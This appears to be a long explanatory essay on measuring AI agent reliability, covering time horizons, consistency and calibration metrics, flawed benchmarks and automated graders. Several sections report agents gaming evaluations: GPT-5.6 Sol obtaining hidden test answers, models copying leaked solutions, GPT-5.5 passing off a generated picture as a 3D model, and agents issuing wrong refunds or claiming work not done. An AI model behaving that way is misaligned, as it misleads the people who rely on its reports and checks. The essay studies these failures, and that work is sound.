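For Opus 4.5 on the original suite, a constant hazard would put the 99% horizon at about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, or roughly four minutes. The type of curve METR uses, drawn through the estimates of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, puts it at about seven seconds. The two answers differ by a factor of nearly 40. The company could delegate a small but useful task if the four-minute figure is right, but almost nothing if the dependable limit is seven seconds.

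Even with one type of curve, the 99% horizon depends on the task suite. Repeating the second calculation with figures from METR's current suite raises the same model's 99% horizon from seven seconds to about 46. Although Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, the Weibull's 99% horizon is, according to Ord, a twentieth as long as that of METR's curve. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

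High-reliability horizons therefore have to be measured directly. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. An agent would have to complete about 300 different tasks of the relevant kind without failing before we could be 95% confident that it succeeds at least 99% of the time. METR's whole suite has 228 tasks, ranging from seconds to days of work. But a shop with thousands of past refund requests can replay several hundred of them in a test environment before it lets the agent handle real money.

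### When length is a fair proxy for difficulty

On the Remote Labor Index, success rates were flat or rose slightly with project length when the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken the professionals. No model could do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. Models took minutes to finish other work that would take a person hours, including some digital art and coding. The Center concluded that time horizons don't suit the index and continues to report the automation rate.

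This is good evidence against using length to predict success across different kinds of work, but weaker evidence about any one kind, because the best agent's successes in July were too few to show how success changes with length within a single field. Longer animations may well be harder than shorter ones, even if animations as a group are not longer than projects in a field where agents do worse.

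METR's own comparisons also suggest that the kind of work matters. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the analysis to areas such as self-driving and computer use. Time horizons grew similarly across these areas but differed greatly in length, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Within software, task length predicts difficulty better, though not evenly. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human takes. They found that it mostly does, except between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly harder for AI models. Raising an agent's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

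Length is probably a fair proxy for difficulty when tasks are of the same kind and the extra time goes into steps that depend on earlier ones, as in debugging a program where each fix reveals another fault. It is a poor proxy when the extra time goes into repetition or into work that is slow for people but not for software. A company deciding whether to give an agent an animation that takes 60 hours to make or a short piece of music to transcribe would learn little from comparing the hours.

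## Reliability as something other than average success

Automation rates and time horizons both describe average success, but two agents with the same average can behave very differently. The difference matters most when nobody checks the results. Reviewers can catch a failure on any task, but without them a company has to know in advance where failures will occur.

### Two agents with the same success rate

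Suppose a shop tests two agents by giving each the same five refund requests many times. The steady agent always gets the same three right and the other two wrong. The erratic agent has a 60% chance of getting any request right on each attempt. Both have an average success rate of 60%.

Two other measures distinguish them. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent's chance of success on a task is p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. A third measure, outcome consistency, is (2p − 1)². It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on the task, and 0 if its chances are even. Averaging each measure over the five requests gives:

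| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

pass@k suits a programmer who generates five versions of a program and keeps one that works. pass^k suits a shop that gets the same kind of request every day and acts on every answer.

If the shop delegates everything, both agents will make the same number of mistakes. But with the steady agent, the shop can give the two difficult kinds of request to a clerk and safely leave the other three to the agent. It can't do this with the erratic agent, which sometimes fails on each kind of request and may also give different answers to two customers with identical claims.

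Inconsistency can be an advantage if software can recognise a correct result. The erratic agent could then try each request up to five times and solve 99% of them, whereas more attempts would not help the steady agent. Without such software, if each request needs only a yes or a no, the erratic agent's majority answer over five runs would be right 68% of the time. However, the shop would have to make these attempts in a test copy of its database, because a mistaken refund may be impossible to reverse.

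Real agents are somewhere in between. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that a GPT-5 agent that operates a computer through its screen had a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36%. It therefore succeeded every time on about 36% of the tasks, failed every time on about 22%, and had mixed results on the other 42% or so.

### Four dimensions from safety engineering

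Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found four recurring concerns in how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing assess reliability. Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions. Robustness means continuing to work when conditions change. Predictability means people can tell when the system is likely to fail, and safety means that failures do limited harm. In aviation, for example, US regulators require flight-critical software to behave deterministically and aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

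Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say this definition doesn't yet suit AI agents. It isn't clear what counts as a failure, since an agent may reach the right result by unsafe steps. Nobody can list in advance the requests and web pages an agent will encounter, either. They offer their measures as a provisional substitute that doesn't cover deliberate attacks or the wider question of whether an agent has the right goals.

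### The twelve measures

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Four of them concern consistency:

- Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², with p estimated from repeated runs of each task.
- Action-mix consistency compares how often the agent uses each type of action from run to run.
- Action-order consistency compares the sequences, by counting the changes needed to turn one into another.
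- Resource consistency falls as costs, running times and other resource use vary more between runs.

Three measures of robustness divide the success rate under altered conditions by the normal success rate, with a maximum of 1. Fault robustness covers tools that time out or return errors. Environment robustness covers changes in format, such as a database switching from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. Prompt robustness covers rephrased instructions. Because these measures are ratios, an agent that rarely succeeds can still score well. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the model a robustness of 0.98 and a success rate of only 20.5%.

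The three measures of predictability use the agent's own estimate of the probability that it succeeded. Calibration is 1 minus the weighted average gap between average confidence and success rate across groups of tasks, grouped by stated confidence. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

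An agent can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination. Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of tasks. One always reports 70% confidence, and the other reports 95% when it has succeeded and 30% when it has failed. The first has perfect calibration, but its confidence doesn't help find the failures. The second has a lower calibration score (about 0.88), but a company could use its confidence to find every failure. The second agent does better on the Brier score, 0.97 to 0.79.

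The last two measures concern safety. Compliance is the share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rules, such as the rule that it must verify a customer's identity. Harm severity covers only the tasks with violations. The worst violation on each task counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the score is 1 minus the average. Together they give:

Safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

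Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports violations on 5.1% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.625. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 0.032, so the safety score is 0.968.

### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. If an agent behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%, good scores on everything else could make it look acceptable. They treat safety as a separate, hard constraint that allows no decline.

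This is sensible, but the safety score is also an average, so it has the same problem. An agent that commits the worst kind of violation on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation on 4%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and an average is least informative in such cases. A company would need to see the number of severe violations as well as the score.

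*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a stricter approach for finance. It uses many of the same measures but doesn't combine them, and testers set minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. This seems better for unattended operation because steady costs can't make up for frequent rule-breaking.

### Testing 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and each has one short correct answer. People typically get over 90% of them right. The second set was the airline part of τ-bench, where agents change bookings and issue refunds for simulated customers. Of its original 50 tasks, 26 remained after those with errors were removed.

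Each model attempted every task five times. For the robustness tests, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, and software changed data formats and made tools fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also read the records and judged which rules the agent had broken.

The next table shows three of the 15 agents, with scores averaged over both tests. The figures come from the project's dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Judging by its scores, Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model tested, ranks lowest.

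| Measure | Lowest-ranked agent | Top-ranked agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 16.7% | 74.6% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Action-mix consistency | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Action-order consistency | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Resource consistency | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Fault robustness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
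| Environment robustness | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Compliance | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Harm severity (higher is milder) | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

### Consistency, and a corrected formula

Outcome consistency across the 15 agents ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. A task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36, and a task with three successes scores 0.04. The most consistent agent therefore had mixed results on between 14% and 20% of tasks, and the least consistent on between 47% and 70%.

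These figures replace lower ones from the preprint. In *New Paper*, their blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30% to 75%. Four readers then found a mistake in the formula, which divided one estimate of the variance between runs by another. With five runs, the first estimate was always 5/4 times the second. Any task with mixed results therefore got a negative score, which the software changed to zero, so four successes out of five scored the same as three.

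The old scores are still meaningful, because they equal the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The new formula somewhat overstates the consistency of erratic agents. Five runs often come out lopsided by chance, so the erratic agent from the refund example would score about 0.23 on average, although its true consistency is 0.04.

Agents were better at repeating the same mix of actions than at repeating their order. An inconsistent order matters if an auditor has to check the steps, but much less if only the result counts.

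Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. Low accuracy may also explain part of the result, because an agent that fails almost every task has very consistent outcomes. In the GAIA results on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page, the least accurate agent, which got 12.9% right, tied for the highest outcome consistency.

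The temperature settings may also have made reasoning models look less consistent than the other models. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero where they could. Reasoning models don't let users change it, so they ran on their default settings.

### Robustness to faults and rephrasing

Most agents scored close to 1 for fault and environment robustness, but the fault test was fairly mild. Software made 20% of tool calls go wrong, but according to the code in the paper's appendix, it then retried each one up to three times with a rising chance of success. All three retries would fail only about 10% of the time, so errors would have reached the agent in about 2% of calls.

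Rephrasing had a larger effect. On GAIA, the agent with the highest overall reliability kept only 77% of its accuracy when the wording changed, which would lower it from 68.5% to about 53%. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because its airline tools allow few courses of action, so a slight misreading does less damage than on the open web.

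However, not all the rewritten questions were equivalent to the originals. One original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. A rewritten version names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the capital. If other rewrites made questions harder or less clear, some of the lost accuracy is due to faulty rewriting rather than the agent.

### Whether agents know when they have failed

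Calibration, or how accurately agents estimate how often they succeed, has improved considerably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, or how well agents can tell which of their answers are wrong, hasn't improved as steadily. It has generally risen on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stayed about the same or fallen in some of the newest models.

Discrimination is probably the more important of the two for unattended operation. A shop might tell its agent to pass a case to a clerk whenever the agent's confidence is below 80%. If the agent is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, the clerk will get a roughly random selection of cases and most of the mistakes will go through unreviewed. On τ-bench, this would have happened with most of the 15 models. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could improve their accuracy by setting aside the cases they were least sure of, and the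 improvement was modest.

Rabanser and colleagues relied on agents' own confidence estimates because most customers have no other way to get one. A separate model that reads the whole record might give better estimates, but it would add cost and delay.

### Rule-breaking

Recent models broke fewer rules than earlier ones. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.2's average severity of 0.625 is between medium and high on their scale. They also used a language model as the judge, and it may make mistakes.

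Almost all of this evidence comes from the 26 airline tasks. On GAIA, agents mostly look things up and have little opportunity to do damage, and none broke a rule on more than about 2% of the GAIA tasks.

### Whether reliability has improved only slightly

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy have brought only small gains in reliability. The top-ranked agent's success rate is 58 percentage points higher than the lowest-ranked agent's, while its reliability is 0.18 higher. Comparing these two extremes exaggerates any trend over time.

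Reliability rose by 0.18, from 0.69 to 0.87, which cut its shortfall from a perfect score by a factor of 2.4, from 0.31 to 0.13. Accuracy rose by 58 points, which cut the failure rate by a factor of 3.3, from 83% to 25%. By this measure, reliability still improved less than accuracy, but the difference is much smaller than the raw gains suggest.

It is also hard to get a very low reliability score. An agent that succeeded or failed on every task by coin toss and always reported 50% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.75. Its robustness would be about 1, because rephrasing a task wouldn't lower its chance of success. If its actions and costs varied as much as those of the average agent on the dashboard, its overall reliability would be about 0.77, higher than that of six of the 15 real agents. The agents' scores therefore all fall in the upper part of the scale, where differences look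 small.

However, some of the improvement may just reflect higher accuracy. More than three quarters of the gain between the lowest-ranked and top-ranked agents comes from the Brier score. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its Brier score equals its success rate, so the score rises with accuracy even if the agent gets no better at recognizing its own failures. The most accurate agent succeeds 80% of the time, so constant certainty would give it 0.80 for calibration, 0.80 for the Brier score and 0.50 for discrimination. Its actual scores are close to these, at 0.80, 0.81 and 0.54. The top-ranked agent scores 0.93 for calibration and 0.75 for discrimination, so its confidence does seem to help distinguish its successes from its failures.

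The results also depend on the task. According to Princeton University's *Agent* page, reliability on τ-bench rose from 0.81 for GPT-5.2 to 0.89 for GPT-5.5, and the success rate rose from 60.3% to 79.5%. In less than five months, the failure rate and the gap between the reliability score and a perfect 1 both fell by more than 40%. On GAIA, Princeton University found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Two agents on GAIA had the same overall reliability of 0.82, although one got 25.7% of its answers right and the other got 76.2% right.

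Rabanser and colleagues' description therefore fits discrimination on open-ended tasks and outcome consistency, which is only slightly higher for the top-ranked agent than for the lowest-ranked. It doesn't fit calibration or compliance, which improved a lot. An outside review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research, objected that the right weights depend on the application and that some dimensions may overlap. A company should look at the separate measures, because the overall score can rise even if the measure it needs doesn't improve.

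The blog post acknowledges that reliability, though improving more slowly than accuracy, may not be improving slowly in absolute terms. If the past trend stayed linear, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. Rabanser and colleagues don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. That is plausible, but their data can't confirm it, because no agent has yet reached 90% overall.

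### Two objections to measuring reliability separately

As long as agents sometimes fail, it matters whether they fail on a fixed set of tasks, like the steady agent, or unpredictably, like the erratic one. One objection is that agents will become reliable as they become more capable, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and right to be certain. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but say that current ones are far from perfect.

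Their dashboard supports the objection more than they concede. The six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate. Part of this link comes from the Brier score, but the link suggests that a company choosing by accuracy alone would usually avoid the least reliable agents. The company still wouldn't learn which tasks to delegate. The most accurate agent also has one of the two lowest discrimination scores of the 15, so it would be a bad choice for a company that relied on an agent's confidence to find errors.

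A weaker form of the objection is that if an agent is accurate enough, failing on only 1% of tasks for example, perhaps nobody needs to predict which ones it will fail. Rabanser and colleagues reply in the blog post that unattended agents in high-stakes settings would need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. The success rate an agent needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An online shop might accept one wrong refund in a hundred if the sums are small and it corrects errors quickly, but a hospital couldn't accept that error rate for drug doses.

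Another objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is consistent but useless, and an agent that always follows the same steps may cope badly with an unexpected obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can leave out or reweight any measure that doesn't suit their purpose. This works for a company assessing an agent for one job, but it also means no single ranking, including the one on the dashboard, can be right for every user.

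### Two tests, one scaffold each

Two sets of tasks cover little of what agents do, and the τ-bench results rest on so few tasks that each one counts for almost four percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one scaffold per test. As the PREreview reviewer notes, companies mostly improve reliability by changing the scaffold, for example by adding retries, fallbacks or steps that a person must approve. The same model could therefore be more or less reliable in a commercial product than in these tests.

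The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and blocked several ways for agents to find the GAIA answers. In late November 2026, the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents. None used Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, the leading models on the Remote Labor Index that month, so the conclusion about slow progress may not apply to those three models.

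A separate test suggests that agents are still inconsistent at office work. The data company Toloka tested 18 models on unpublished business tasks and reported the results in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded in all five attempts on 52% of the tasks. Toloka designed and ran the test itself, and the figure doesn't show how many of the other tasks GPT-5.5 could do only some of the time and how many it could never do.

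When the shop replays its past refund requests, it could run each type five times and let the agent handle only the types it got right every time. But an agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would pass all five 59% of the time. Five runs are enough to catch an erratic agent, but more are needed to show that an agent is dependable.

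## Whether a finished result is valid

When the shop replays its old refund requests, a grader (a person or a program) has to decide which attempts succeeded. People often call an attempt a success if the agent reports that it has done the job, if the grader records a pass, or if the work is what the shop asked for. Only the last of these makes a result valid, meaning that it does what the person who set the task wanted, by means that person would accept.

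Even for a single refund, the agent's report, the automated check and the shop's own judgment can disagree. An agent may tell a customer that her money is on its way without having called the refund tool, and a program that inspects the database will catch this. But if whoever wrote the program's answer key misread the returns policy, the program will pass a refund that the shop didn't owe and fail one that it did. An agent may also issue a refund without getting the customer's confirmation, report it truthfully and pass the check, although the shop would not accept the way it was done.

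When nobody checks an agent's work, a company can judge the result only by the agent's own report and any automatic grader the company has set up. Agents' confidence is often a poor guide to which tasks they got right, so the company has to rely mostly on the grader.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

Even in widely used tests, graders pass some wrong results and fail some correct ones. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier check by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in them, such as wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. An agent that solves such a task and is rightly confident gets marked as both wrong and overconfident. On the 26 sound tasks, all the agents were more accurate and nearly all scored better on predictability and safety, so some of their apparent unreliability had come from errors in the test.

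With GAIA, the larger risk was that agents would pass tasks they hadn't solved. Researchers at Princeton University found three ways for agents to get at the answers. The file that held each question also held its answer, in a folder the agent could open. The names of attached files revealed which test the agent was taking. Copies of the answers were also on public websites, which agents visited directly in many cases. The team removed the answers and the revealing names and blocked the sites. The audit also found that a missing software component had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet, so the old scores could have been too high on some tasks and too low on others.

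The best-documented errors are in programming tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of a fault and has to fix the code. It succeeds if its code passes hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

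In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests requires a function name that the description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. One description mentions only one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also check the repair of two others.

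About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are flawed. An agent that relied only on the descriptions would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. But agents could also draw on what they had seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them it used the release notes of a later version of the software. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, which means the models had seen those problems in training.

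OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and engineers put the figure at 34.1%. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit posted on the forum LessWrong, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some tasks had tests that were too strict, while others had tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks.

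The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points, so at least ten points of that score came from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be legitimate, because an agent can guess a requirement that the description leaves out, but others are not. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ratings firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

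### Automated judges

A bathroom design can't be checked against an answer key, and human judges are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate the judging of the Remote Labor Index. It built an agent that opens the AI's deliverable and the professional's in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center set the agent's pass mark so that its overall pass rate for four older models matched the 3.3% given by human judges, then used the same pass mark on two newer models.

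| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |

People rejected at least 28 of the 43 GPT-5.5 deliverables that the automated judge passed. That minimum assumes the judge passed everything people accepted. A company that sent clients whatever the judge passed would therefore send mostly unacceptable work.

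The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (identical orders would give 1). The judge is therefore useful for tracking progress or choosing between agents. But a ranking averages over many projects, so errors on individual ones matter less than they do in unattended operation, where the verdict on each deliverable must be correct.

The Center's explanation is that checking this kind of work is itself difficult for an agent. The judge has to open the files in the right professional programs, use those programs competently and look for faults as a client would. Agents are still weak at these skills, so the judge has the same limitations as the agents it grades.

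In one project, the client supplied a scanned plan, site photographs and measurements, and wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. Such images normally come from a 3D model of the room. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, while its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. Someone who looked only at the picture would probably approve it. A judge has to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry to catch the fake.

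This may also be why the pass mark stopped working. A superficial judge could reject the older models' failures if they mostly looked bad at first glance, but some of the newer models' failures show up only when someone opens the file. The Center didn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, better judges won't necessarily solve the problem, because the agents they grade will also produce more polished work.

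Judging documents seems to be easier than judging 3D models. On GDPval, which consists mostly of written work, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts only about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. A language model can read a report directly, but it has to operate other software to inspect a 3D model.

### Satisfying the grader without doing the task

Reward hacking means satisfying a test or grader without doing the task it is meant to measure. The bathroom picture is in effect an example, because the client wanted to see the room in the 3D model and the picture shows a different one. This holds whether or not the AI had anything like an intention to deceive.

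METR (2026) ran into the problem on a larger scale when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In some cases the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

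| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removes all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting those attempts as failures may underrate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

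For a company that wants to run the agent unsupervised, 11.3 hours is the most relevant of the three figures, because a result reached by forbidden means isn't valid. Even that figure could be too high, since METR can only penalize the cheating it detects. A company that relied on a grader that ignores cheating would see only the figure of over 270 hours, which is about 24 times as long.

METR adds that other test results, which OpenAI shared with it, suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities are not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

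### Open-ended research

An agent can also produce an invalid result without cheating. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running Opus 4.8 and asked the papers' authors to grade what it produced. One question was about the personas language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike the kind it was built to handle.

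Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for computing. The agents read the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. They overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the scaffold, which the research team fixed. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

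The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own first approaches. But they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, gave up the most ambitious ones within the first ten hours, and wrote up negative results. In the paper on tables, the agent found that a few signals from inside the model didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

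Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the agents' code and records and found no significant reward hacking. Helper agents gave the main agent invented or misleading results five times, but the main agent had been told to double-check their work and caught every case. The agents also supplied code to reproduce each result in their papers. Someone who checked only that the numbers were real would have passed both papers, even though their conclusions were unsupported.

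The agents didn't claim to have succeeded either. A separate reviewing agent, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the faults the authors later raised, but mixed the serious ones with minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

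Kirgis and colleagues point out that their test can't even show that an AI reviewer can identify bad research, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times. A company would need to know that the reviewer also accepts good work.

The study's graders weren't neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own way of answering the question. The team also discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold failed in much the same way, which makes the first scaffold a less likely cause. But the study covered only two questions, which is weak evidence about research in general, and stronger models have come out since.

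Anonymous peer review would avoid the bias, but it is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a system produces valid research.

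### Code that passes its tests

In programming, an automatic test seems to establish much more about whether a result is valid. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) checked this by having maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, review pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI, 265 of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

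Maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI's changes that passed the tests. This figure allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, which METR measured by mixing in human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of those. Some of the AI's changes didn't follow the project's style or conventions. Others passed the tests but broke other code or didn't properly fix the fault.

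METR also checked for the opposite error, in which tests reject a valid change. It gave maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they judged that this error had occurred on only one problem. OpenAI found that most of the often-failed problems had flawed tests, but its engineers asked whether a test could reject a correct fix, while METR's maintainers asked whether a particular fix was good enough. Both findings can be true because an agent's fix can fail an unfair test and also be wrong. METR's sample was also small and covered only three of the benchmark's twelve projects.

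The gap between passing tests and being accepted matters more when nobody is there to fix the agent's work. In an earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but none of the 15 changes that METR's staff reviewed was ready to use. The staff estimated that a programmer would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four that had passed. The original developers had spent 1.3 hours on a typical task, so the agent can still save a programmer time, but if it had been working unattended, it would have put unfinished code into the project.

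The agents in METR's study had one attempt, without the feedback that human developers usually get, and better instructions might remove many of the faults. METR therefore doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share for current models may be quite different.

Better graders are also possible. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, built a test called FrontierCode with help from more than 20 maintainers. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* claims that the test wrongly passes bad code 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a submission earns points on weighted criteria but scores zero if it fails any essential one. Cognition reports 40 hours of effort per task. That is reasonable for a test that many companies will use, but few would put that much effort into checking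 a job they want done once.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a much stronger check. A person can state a theorem in a formal language such as Lean, and an agent can try to prove it in the same language. A small program then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules of logic. If every step does, the theorem is proved, however unreliable the agent is. The checker can be far simpler than the agent, because checking a formal proof is much easier than finding one. Even an erratic agent is useful, because it can keep trying until a proof passes.

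The check covers only the formal statement, so someone has to make sure that the statement matches what they mean. Suppose a company asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the company should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Writing such requirements can be hard for a large program, but reading a statement is usually much less work than reading the proof. A person also has to confirm that the agent hasn't added an assumption and, if the agent translated the original question into formal language, that the translation is accurate.

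A correct proof also does not show that the theorem was worth proving. A formal check could have confirmed every calculation in the two rejected research papers, and the papers still would not have answered their questions.

### When nobody needs to look

An automatic check can replace a person at the end of a task if someone has written down everything that matters about the result and the check covers all of it. The agent must also be unable to see the answers or alter the check, and code must enforce any limits on how the agent may work. A proof of a carefully stated theorem can meet these conditions, but ordinary software tests usually leave out part of what the maintainers want. Nobody knows how to write down the whole standard for a bathroom design or a research paper in advance.

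Refunds fall in between. Code can verify that the sum matches the order, that the money goes back to the customer's own account and that she hasn't already had a refund, but not her claim that the bottle arrived cracked. The shop could let the agent settle refunds that code can fully check and send disputed claims to a clerk, provided that the scaffold, not the agent, decides which cases are disputed.

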